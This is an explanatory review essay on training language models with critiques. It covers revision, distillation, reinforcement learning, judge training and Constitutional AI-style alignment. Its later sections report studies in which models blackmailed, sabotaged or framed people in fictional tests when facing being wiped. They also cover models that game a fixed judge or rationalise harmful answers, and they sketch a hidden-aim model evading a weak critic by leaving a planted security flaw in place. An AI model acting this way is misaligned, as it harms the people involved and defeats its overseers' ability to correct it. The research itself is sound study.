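Standalone quality is thus a useful target when the reward measures it well, but it doesn't account for what the refiner does with the advice. The revision-based rewards are also incomplete, because none of them compares the revision with one made without a critique.

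The main argument for still using standalone measures is that they save training time. In ECHO, generating the new attempts took 83–91% of the training time, while writing the critiques took only a few per cent. A developer could do most of the training with a reward for sound verdicts or key points, then generate revisions only near the end, when the critic's judgement is good enough for its advice to matter.

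## Can the gains from critiques be trained into the model itself?

Revising an answer doesn't change the model's parameters, so the gain disappears after the conversation unless the model also learns from it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) tries to make the gain last by using a model that has read feedback to teach the same model without that feedback.

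Learning from critiques is harder than following them. A model can use a critique such as "Ronald's meeting is too short" to fix one plan, but after training it must make plans involving other people and times without a critique. A critique that is ideal for fixing one plan may therefore do little to improve later ones.

### Answering as if the critique were there

Jin and colleagues use one model as both teacher and student. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and a weak critic criticises each of them. The teacher is the strong model with the critique in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. Both go through the original answer token by token, giving a probability to each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

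loss = sum over tokens of KL( p(next token | x, y₀ so far) ‖ p(next token | x, c, y₀ so far) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Suppose a model is writing the San Francisco plan and has reached the end time of Ronald's meeting. If it has just read a note that he gets only 60 minutes, it would probably give more weight to 10:45 and less to 10:30. The student learns to shift its probabilities the same way without the note.

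Jin and colleagues use the revised answer only to filter critiques, never as a training target. They keep a critique if the revision made with it is correct and a rubric check finds the critique relevant and useful. After each round, the updated model writes new answers and receives new critiques.

Training Phi-4 with critiques from the much smaller Phi-4-mini raised its average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. All 13 scores recorded during training were at least 2.6 points above the starting score, so the improvement doesn't depend on picking the highest one. Without training, Phi-4 scored 72.1% when it revised its answers using Phi-4-mini's critiques. Training captured about two-thirds of that gain at its peak.

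The reasoning results are weaker. Qwen3-4B's score on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The average over the ten rounds was 40.5%. There may be a real gain of a point or two, but the peak exaggerates it, because the highest of ten fluctuating scores will usually include some luck.

The filter also undercuts the method's purpose, which is to let a weak supervisor help when it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Filtering requires knowing whether the revision is correct, and a developer who knows that could reward correct answers directly. A critique can also pass the filter when the first answer was already right and stayed right after revision. Jin and colleagues compared their best and worst critiques only on the frozen model, so the training results don't show how much critique quality contributed.

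### Learning with the critique in view

In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a larger teacher model helps train a smaller student model. The student answers a question, and the teacher criticises the answer and writes a corrected one. The student is then trained to produce the corrected answer from the question, its own answer and the critique. At test time it is given only the question, so it is never trained on the exact task it is tested on.

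Training the gains from critiques into the model works surprisingly well. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher and 100,000 questions, this training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on five maths benchmarks from 41.3% to 46.9%, compared with 43.7% when the model learned from the teacher's direct answers instead.

A smaller experiment comes close to the ideal test of how critique quality affects the trained model. Using about 10,000 problems, the researchers changed only the critiques and kept the student's answers and the teacher's corrections the same. They trained with the original critiques, critiques of other problems, or a fixed sentence saying the answer was incorrect and asking for a correction. The scores are percentages, averaged over three training runs for each kind of critique.

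| Critiques in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.6 | 22.5 | 3.3 |
| Matching critiques | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| The same general sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Critiques of other problems | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

The three kinds of critique rank in the same order as in Kim and colleagues' revision experiment, with matching critiques first and mismatched ones last. But AMC23 has only 40 problems and AIME 30, so the large percentage gaps there represent few problems. Across all 570 problems, training with the general sentence led to about 20 more correct answers than no training, and matching critiques added about 11 more, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement came without a real critique. On easier grade-school problems, all three kinds of critique gave the same result.

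This test probably understates the value of good critiques, because every student learned from corrections that the teacher wrote after reading the matching critiques. In practice, a bad critique could also lead the teacher to write a bad correction, which the test rules out.

Removing the critiques hurt performance more in the full-size experiment. The paper reports a 114% drop on AMC23. A test score can't fall by more than 100%, but the figure fits a fall from 37.5% to 17.5%, or from 15 problems solved to 7, which is below the untrained model's score. Without a critique, the prompt doesn't indicate whether the student's own answer is any good, which may explain why even a general sentence helped more than no critique.

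Higher scores also don't prove that the student learned sound reasoning. In one published example, the problem is whether a graph can have nine points with given numbers of connections. The trained student correctly answers that it can, but its construction begins by joining three points into a triangle, which gives each of them two connections instead of the required one.

### Learning to write the critique

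A model can also train on the critiques themselves, learning to explain what is wrong with an answer. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on critiquing alone improved a model's answers, though far less than training on answering did, and that training on both worked best.

This approach can change how a model writes as well as how it reasons. In Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' tests, training a version of Llama-3.1-8B to imitate GPT-4o's critiques lowered its IFEval score from 76.9% to 55.6%. Models trained this way sometimes ended an ordinary answer with a verdict, such as "Conclusion: right", as if grading someone else's work. Training on corrections left the IFEval score almost unchanged, at 76.1%.

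Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had models criticise their own answers at length, kept the critiques that reached the right conclusion, and trained the models to write critiques like these. They also tried critiques from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The table shows results on AIME 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter model. In the middle column, this model corrects another model's answers, 23.3% of which were already right.

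| Critiques in training | Right after correcting another model | Right when answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 55.6% |
| Written by the model itself | 33.3% | 60.2% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 40.0% | 60.2% |

The difference between 40.0% and 33.3% is two problems out of 30, too few to show that the stronger model's critiques were better for training. The scores for answering alone are identical, and they are more reliable because they average 16 attempts per problem. So training on the stronger model's critiques didn't produce a better solver, though it may have produced a slightly better critic. The two sets of critiques may also have been fairly close in quality, because filtering for right conclusions removes many of the weaker model's worst critiques.

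Wang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring how truthful, specific and constructive the model's reflections were. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks rose from 61.7% to 65.1%, and its corrections now raised the other model's score to 50.0%. In a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding only reflection quality or only right answers brought AIME 2024 scores to about 42 to 44%, while rewarding both produced a peak near 49%. However, they report a score of 44.2% for the finished model, so combining the rewards may help less than the peak suggests.

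#### Critiques compared with corrections

If a critique says that Ronald needs 75 minutes, the corrected plan already contains that information. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the critique adds anything to the correction. Four models attempted customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and bought items in a simulated online store. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, marked each wrong action, explained the mistake and supplied a better action. The researchers then kept the mistake in the prompt and trained the models to write the correction, the critique or both.

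The average success rate across the eight combinations of model and task was 42.8% before training, 52.5% after training on corrections, 57.4% after training on critiques and 59.5% after training on both. Training on critiques worked better than training on corrections in all eight cases. Nearly half of the average difference comes from one small model on the online store task, but the typical advantage was about 3 points. A critique often implies the right action, so the models may have learned the correction along with the reason for it.

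The experiment also tested an expert that couldn't see the reference actions and marking criteria, which the expert normally saw but the students never did. Its critiques led to success rates 7.5 points lower on average than the informed expert's in the customer-service tasks. Two of the three students did worse with these critiques than after learning only the informed expert's corrections, in one case 44.7% compared with 49.7%.

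This is one of the largest effects of better feedback on a trained model, but the critiques weren't the only thing that changed. An expert that can't see the reference actions also makes more mistakes about which actions were wrong and what to do instead.

### Critiques during reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on problems the model always gets wrong. With GRPO, for example, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt scores zero. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions.

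*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques to break this deadlock. When every attempt fails, the model uses critiques to revise its answers, and some of the revisions join the failed attempts. With seven failures and one correct revision, the average reward is 1/8, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. Training then makes the model more likely to give the revision when it sees only the question. Training also gives extra weight to the parts of a correct revision that the model would have been unlikely to write.

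The researchers compared three kinds of critique. The table shows average percentages over eight benchmarks in maths, science and general knowledge.

| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Right or wrong, as a score only | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| A sentence saying the solution is wrong | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| The same sentence and the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
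| A step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

More informative critiques gave better models in both columns. The bare sentence also gives the model a second attempt, so the further gain of 2.2 to 2.5 points suggests that the explanations helped. But some of the difference could come from the reward, because the critic's own verdict served as the reward when it wrote step-by-step critiques, while a program checked the answers in the other conditions.

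Critique quality had a far larger effect on the revisions than on the trained model. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B kept failing, the bare sentence led to at least one correct revision for 7%, and step-by-step critiques for 55%. After training, the difference was 2.5 points. This makes sense because training used critiques only when every attempt had failed, and learning to solve one problem helps only partly with others. So we can't use a large improvement in revisions to predict how much the model will learn.

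How the model learns from the revisions also matters. Adding critique-based revisions to the training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by only 0.6 points, and choosing the better revisions added 0.7. Giving extra weight to unlikely but successful steps added 3.1. That last change works only if there are good revisions to learn from, so part of its gain comes from the critiques.

### Feedback that trains the judge

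In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use feedback to improve the reward model that trains the model that writes the answers, rather than to revise the answers themselves. They aim to make the most of an expert who can judge answers well but has time to judge only a few.

A strong Claude model stood in for the expert. The writers were Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. Another copy of each model judged its work. The writer trained on the judge's scores, the expert wrote comments on some of the writer's new work, and the judge learned from those comments before training continued. The judge has to be updated because a writer eventually learns to get high scores from a fixed judge in ways the expert dislikes.

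The researchers measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the writer achieved:

share recovered = (final score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The expert gives all three scores. The best score comes from training directly on the expert's grades, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The "fewer" figures in the table are relative to that number.

| How the judge learned | Stories | Experiment plans |
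|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Feedback or rubrics in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Ye and Benton compared written feedback with numerical scores, so their results don't show whether written feedback works better than the preference labels that developers more often collect. A story judge trained only on scores did poorly, even with as much data as the most successful version. Within 200 training steps of each update, the writing model was learning to raise the judge's rating at the expense of the expert's. A judge trained only on comments did as well as one trained on comments and scores together.

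The comments therefore seem to contain most of what the judge needed. But the scores-only judge gave a number directly, while the other judges wrote out their reasoning first, which may itself make a judge harder to fool. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice and didn't compare better comments with worse ones.

### More data, a stronger teacher or better critiques?

Extra training data can't easily explain all these gains. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B stayed at its plateau even when score-based training used eight times as many questions. Wang and colleagues compared training models on their own critiques with training them on the same number of their own correct answers, and the models trained on critiques averaged 0.8 to 2.6 points higher. Some of that advantage may come from the choice of problems, since the critiques also cover problems the model first got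 wrong, which are probably harder.

A stronger teacher isn't essential either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% with its own critiques, almost the same as the 68.3% in the table. Qwen2.5-7B reached 48.0% with critiques from a specialist critic with 7 billion parameters, 47.1% with critiques from GPT-4o and 46.8% with critiques from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Gemma 4 31B also improved by 4.3 and 7.9 points on Zeng and colleagues' two sets of tasks when it learned from its own critiques, although it could see the reference actions while writing them.

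The best evidence that critique quality matters comes from experiments that varied the critiques' content. Models learned more from matching critiques than from mismatched ones, more from explanations than from bare verdicts, and more from an informed expert's feedback than from an uninformed one's. Kim and colleagues' comparison of writers trained with different critics supports the same conclusion. A model can therefore learn something lasting from critiques, though it learns less from useless or misleading ones.

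There is much less evidence that a very good critique teaches more than a fairly good one. DeepSeek-R1's critiques didn't improve unaided answers more than the smaller model's own critiques did, and the size of the critic made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' training. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues have much of the material for a direct test, because they had a model rate 20,000 of their critiques for how specific and informative they were. They used the ratings to describe the data, but didn't train separate student models on the higher- and lower-rated critiques.

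## Do better critiques make models better aligned?

Training on revised answers can make a model less harmful, and in one recent experiment it nearly eliminated a model's blackmail and sabotage in fictional tests. But hardly any of this research compares good critiques with poor ones, so it is better evidence about whether revising helps than about whether better critiques help. The results also depend heavily on what the researchers count as alignment.

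### What counts as alignment

Sun and colleagues suggested in 2024 that judging critiques well could improve alignment. Their evidence was that people preferred one revised answer to another on tasks such as question answering and summarising. Accuracy is part of what people want from a model, but a model that would help someone plan a robbery could do as well on these tasks as one that wouldn't.

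Jin and colleagues use IFEval, the instruction-following test, as their alignment benchmark. But following instructions can conflict with other kinds of alignment. Bai and colleagues note that training a model to be helpful tends to make it more harmful, because it also becomes willing to obey malicious requests.

Harmlessness is closer to what most people worry about, but harmlessness ratings depend on the instructions given to raters. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers only which reply was more harmless, which favoured models that dodged sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that". For Constitutional AI, they told workers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The gap in harmlessness between their helpful-only model and the model trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than before, and they suspect that the new instructions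 caused this.

All these measures are based on what a model writes in response to a question or request. They mostly leave out honesty, except where a false statement makes an answer wrong. They also leave out what a model does when it works alone with access to email or files, and whether it behaves differently when it believes nobody is checking. A model could improve on all these measures and still pursue an aim its developers would reject.

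### Constitutional AI's test of critiques

Constitutional AI starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which answers many harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends a made-up app. When prompted to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, the model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. It is then prompted to rewrite the reply without any such content, and the new reply advises against hacking the wifi.

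Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, picking one of their 16 principles at random for each round. They then trained a fresh model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful.

They also tried skipping the critique and asking for the rewrite directly. A separate model trained on human judgements of harmlessness scored both kinds of revision. Critiques led to better scores when the revising model was small. For large models, the paper's text reports no noticeable difference, while a caption describes revisions with critiques as always slightly better, so any benefit was small.

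The researchers read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The model's revisions were still generally more harmless than its first replies.

One published series of critiques and revisions shows how this can happen. The model had explained how to steal from a grocery store, and its first revision told the user not to steal and suggested food banks. The second critique called this reply perfect, and little changed. The third was that the reply should mention that theft is illegal, which it already did. The fourth was that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, though the user had never mentioned any, and the last revision no longer said that theft was illegal. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round, and the next three rounds of mostly useless criticism did little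 harm.

#### Good revisions from bad critiques

This seems to count against the 2024 claim, since inaccurate critiques accompanied better revisions. But in the published example, the revision request already listed the kinds of content to remove. A refiner told to remove anything illegal doesn't need a critique to explain that hacking is illegal. The critique can add something only when the harm is less obvious, but people had written many of these prompts specifically to provoke harmful replies.

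Harmlessness is also easier to achieve than accuracy. A maths problem usually has one right answer, but many different polite refusals could replace a harmful reply. There are therefore fewer ways for a misleading critique to spoil the result. It can still make the reply less informative, as it did when the last revision left out that theft is illegal, but a harmlessness score might not show that.

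So the test is good evidence that a large model can make its replies less harmful without a written critique. It is weak evidence about critique quality, because Bai and colleagues didn't compare accurate critiques with inaccurate ones. They also trained only on the critiqued revisions, so we don't know whether training on direct revisions would have produced a different model. They kept the critiques because writing them might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it uncover subtler harms.

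Much of the method's success also came from its second stage, which doesn't use revisions. After the first stage, the new model was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than one trained on human judgements of harm. It became more harmless than both only after the second stage, which was reinforcement learning based on an AI's choices between pairs of replies. When the AI reasoned in writing before each choice, which is a little like writing a critique, the trained model seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

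### Small models as their own critics

The 2022 result suggests that small models have the most to gain from critiques, but they may also be the worst at writing them. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One was a Llama model that had been trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse, to separate the effect of the critiques from that of earlier safety training. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

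The two Llama-based models became much less harmful, and the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave no harmful revised answers in several of the six categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved less. Their critiques often missed the harm, and some suggested improvements to the harmful answer.

This may mean that better critiques led to safer answers. But each model critiqued and revised its own answers, and a model that fails to detect harm when it writes a critique will probably also fail to detect it when it revises. Giving Gemma the Llama model's critiques would have tested whether the critiques themselves made the difference.

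The prompts also pushed every model towards refusing. The critique prompt told the model to recommend a refusal if necessary, and the revision prompt told it to refuse if the question itself was harmful, regardless of the critique. Chacón Menke and Tan didn't include a no-critique baseline, so the critiques may have been unnecessary for many of the refusals.

Llama 3.1 often identified the harm correctly but then added warnings to the harmful answer instead of withdrawing it. This is a failure of the refiner, so a better critique might not have prevented it.

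Qwen failed differently, possibly as a side effect of suppressing its refusals. Its score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because it almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. It still scored between 68% and 88% on multiple-choice safety tests, so it seems to have kept much of its knowledge about harm but failed to apply it when writing a critique.

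#### Training a small model on its revisions

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, trained Llama 3-8B with both stages of Constitutional AI, using GPT-4o to choose between replies and DPO in place of the original reinforcement learning. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell 29 percentage points, from 71% to 42%, which the paper reports in relative terms as a 40% gain in harmlessness. Helpfulness fell by almost 10%, from 6.05 to 5.46 on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary two-turn conversation.

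Zhang suggests that helpfulness fell because the model declined some toxic questions. That is hard to reconcile with the detailed scores, in which first replies lost only 0.22 points while second replies lost 1.00. Refusing more often wouldn't obviously affect the second turn so much more than the first.

Another fault could be partly responsible. The trained model sometimes got stuck at the end of a reply, repeatedly offering more help and wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced the problem to revisions in the training data that ended in repeated emojis. These revisions may well have been less harmful than the original replies, but the model also learned to repeat itself from them. Instructions to look for harm don't cover repeated emojis, so a critique can be accurate about harm and still let a bad training example through. Zhang recommends cleaning the revisions before training, perhaps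 with a stronger model.

The results compare the starting model only with the finished one, so we can't tell how many of the 29 points came from the critiques. Some must have come from GPT-4o's choices in the second stage.

### Critiques based on law

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) takes the critic's principles from the French penal code instead of writing new ones. The method first sorts a request into one or more of five themes, such as fraud, violence or discrimination. The model answers the request, reads the relevant articles of the code and explains whether its answer could lead to a violation of any of them. It then rewrites the answer.

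The researchers compared this with the critique and revision stage of Constitutional AI on 1,000 requests written to get past safety training. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

| Model | First answer | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 29.5 | 21.8 |

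A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found more harm overall but also favoured the legal method for all three models. The advantage was roughly 8 to 13 percentage points across both judges.

The legal method and Constitutional AI revised the same first answers, so the legal method did not build on earlier constitutional revisions. It also got only one round of critique and revision, while Constitutional AI got four. The number of rounds therefore can't explain the legal method's advantage, unless Constitutional AI's later rounds made its answers worse.

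The methods also differed in ways besides the content of their critiques. The legal method's revision prompt was much stricter. It ruled out anything that could encourage harm, even indirectly or in fiction, and wrapping a harmful request in a story is a common way to get past safety training. The legal method also chose articles that matched the topic of the request, whereas Constitutional AI picks its principles at random. The researchers tested only requests that fitted one of their five themes, so the legal method always had relevant articles to use.

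A fairer comparison would use the same revision prompt throughout and change only what the critic reads. The critic could read the right articles, articles about a different crime, or just the name of the offence. Delage and colleagues leave open whether the name alone would be enough, though they report preliminary signs that the full text helps, especially with weaker models.

The effect on usefulness is also unclear. The judges gave each revision a second score, meant to penalise answers that were safe but no longer relevant or helpful. In the published results, this score always equals 100% minus the share of harmful answers, so either usefulness never affected the score or the two measures weren't separate.

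Law has some advantages as a standard for critics, since it is public and a developer doesn't have to invent it, but it covers only part of what people mean by harm. Some of the requests that fitted none of the five themes were about false historical events, which may be misleading without being illegal.

### Principles from people's reasons

Another way to set the critic's standards is to ask people what they want and why. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to derive ten principles from people's reasons for preferring one answer to another and their views on how AI should behave in general. For comparison, they derived ten more principles from the recorded preferences alone.

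The principles from preferences alone were almost all about style, such as using a clear structure and giving plenty of detail. The list based on reasons and values also contained principles about avoiding harmful or false information and acting without bias. Of the 51 people who compared the two lists, 41 preferred the second for their own use.

Bell and colleagues then trained a copy of Mistral 7B with each list, using the same procedure for both. The model trained on reasons and values made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its replies to 100 provocative prompts, compared with 37% for the other model. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the researchers classified the replies themselves. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and social bias, but none of the replies from the model trained on reasons and values contained discriminatory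 content, compared with 6% of the other model's.

This study comes closer than the other harmlessness studies to the comparison needed for the 2024 claim, because it changes the critic's principles and then tests the trained models without critiques. But a critic that checks for clear structure will give little feedback about danger, so the study again compares relevant critiques with largely irrelevant ones.

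The critiques may not be the main cause. The same principles guided the preference stage, in which GPT-4.1 mini chose between two replies to a harmful request. A principle such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" could favour the reply with fuller instructions for doing harm. Some of the difference between the models might therefore come from the style principles making one more dangerous, rather than from the other principles making its counterpart safer. Testing the models before the preference stage would help to separate the effect of the critiques from that of the preference stage.

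### From harmful replies to harmful actions

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave and why. Claude uses the document to create training data, including conversations, replies that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible replies. Anthropic traces these methods to Constitutional AI but doesn't mention a critique step in its announcement. The company also warns that training may not produce the behaviour the constitution describes.

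Four months later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, described one such method in more detail. The team wanted to stop models from doing harm to achieve their goals in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, a model that faces being wiped can blackmail the person responsible. In others, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

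The researchers' most efficient remedy was to train the model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face. Claude drafted a reply, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit the constitution better. Training on the rewritten replies reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, only slightly lower than before training.

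Revision can therefore affect much more than the tone of a model's replies. The tests measured what the model did while pursuing a goal, in situations very different from the training conversations. The result also didn't require a more capable teacher, because Claude Sonnet 4 had written and revised the replies.

It still tests revision without comparing better and worse critiques. Claude reviewed and rewrote each reply in a single step, and the constitution may have been all the guidance it needed. To isolate the effect of critique quality, the researchers would have to collect written critiques of varying quality for the same drafts, in a step separate from the rewriting.

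A related experiment suggests that critiques might make a large difference if they asked for better reasons for an AI's actions. Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests, and misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When they had the AI in the examples reason more about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The actions were right in both sets, so a critic that checked only the actions would have found nothing to improve.

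The same work shows that results from a narrow test can be misleading. Training on scenarios similar to the tests reduced misbehaviour in those tests but not in a broader automated audit. The researchers also caution that even a model that never misbehaves in their tests may still behave harmfully elsewhere.

#### Rules and honesty

Learning a constitution doesn't necessarily make a model more honest. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow five rules, including being honest and avoiding harm. They used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with an LLM judge, but no critique and revision loop.

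The model learned some of its rules almost perfectly, including an artificial preference for American companies. Its rate of lying on factual questions fell during the first two stages of training, then returned close to its original level after reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained three models on versions of the constitution that gave different reasons for the rules. In tests similar to Anthropic's tests of harmful actions, two of these models did somewhat worse than the original and the third did about the same. A judge's approval of a model's answers was therefore a poor guide to the model's honesty and its behaviour as an agent.

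Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. By the end, the models that had learned the constitution gave harmful answers about as often as the original model did after the same training. In 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning argued that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. A model that makes such excuses might repeat them when it critiques its own answers, and so approve harmful ones.

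### Supervising a stronger model

Critiques are most attractive when the model is more capable than its supervisor, because, as Jin and colleagues argue, a weak critic can give useful advice on a problem it couldn't solve. Bai and colleagues hoped that AI supervision would let people focus on a small amount of high-quality oversight that others can read, instead of tens of thousands of preference labels. They added that AI supervision may work only if the supervisor stays aligned and its abilities keep pace with the model's.

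Weak critiques have a further advantage over weak labels. If a developer trains a strong model to copy a weak model's answers, the strong model may learn the weak model's mistakes. A strong model that receives critiques can reject bad advice and use its own knowledge.

The strong model's freedom to accept or ignore parts of a critique helps only if the model is trying to give a good answer. Jin and colleagues' method trains the strong model to answer as it would after reading a critique, so it learns from the way it already tends to use the advice. This makes sense in maths, where the strong model knows more than its critic. But if the model had a hidden aim, it could accept the harmless parts of a critique and ignore anything that threatened that aim.

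Suppose a model writes a program with a security flaw, and a weak critic says only that the code needs more checks. A model that had made an honest mistake might find the flaw and fix it, but one that had planted the flaw deliberately could add unrelated checks and leave it in place. The critic might be satisfied in both cases, even though its advice was sound.

Jin and colleagues mention earlier research in which strong models satisfied a weak supervisor on prompts it understood but remained misaligned on others. In their own experiments, training with weak critiques improved instruction following. The experiments can't show whether such training also leaves this kind of misalignment, because the tests involved no hidden aims and gave the models no incentive to deceive.

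Harmlessness tests don't fill this gap, because they mostly show whether a model refuses requests that its developers already recognise as harmful. Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios are more relevant, since they give the model a goal and a harmful way to achieve it. But the reviewer was as capable as the model it was helping to train. Repeating the experiment with reviews from a much weaker model, some careful and some careless, would show whether a weak critic can reduce harmful actions and how much the quality of its critiques matters. Testing for deception would be harder, because researchers would first have to give a model a secret aim, then check whether training with critiques removed the aim or only taught the model to hide it better.
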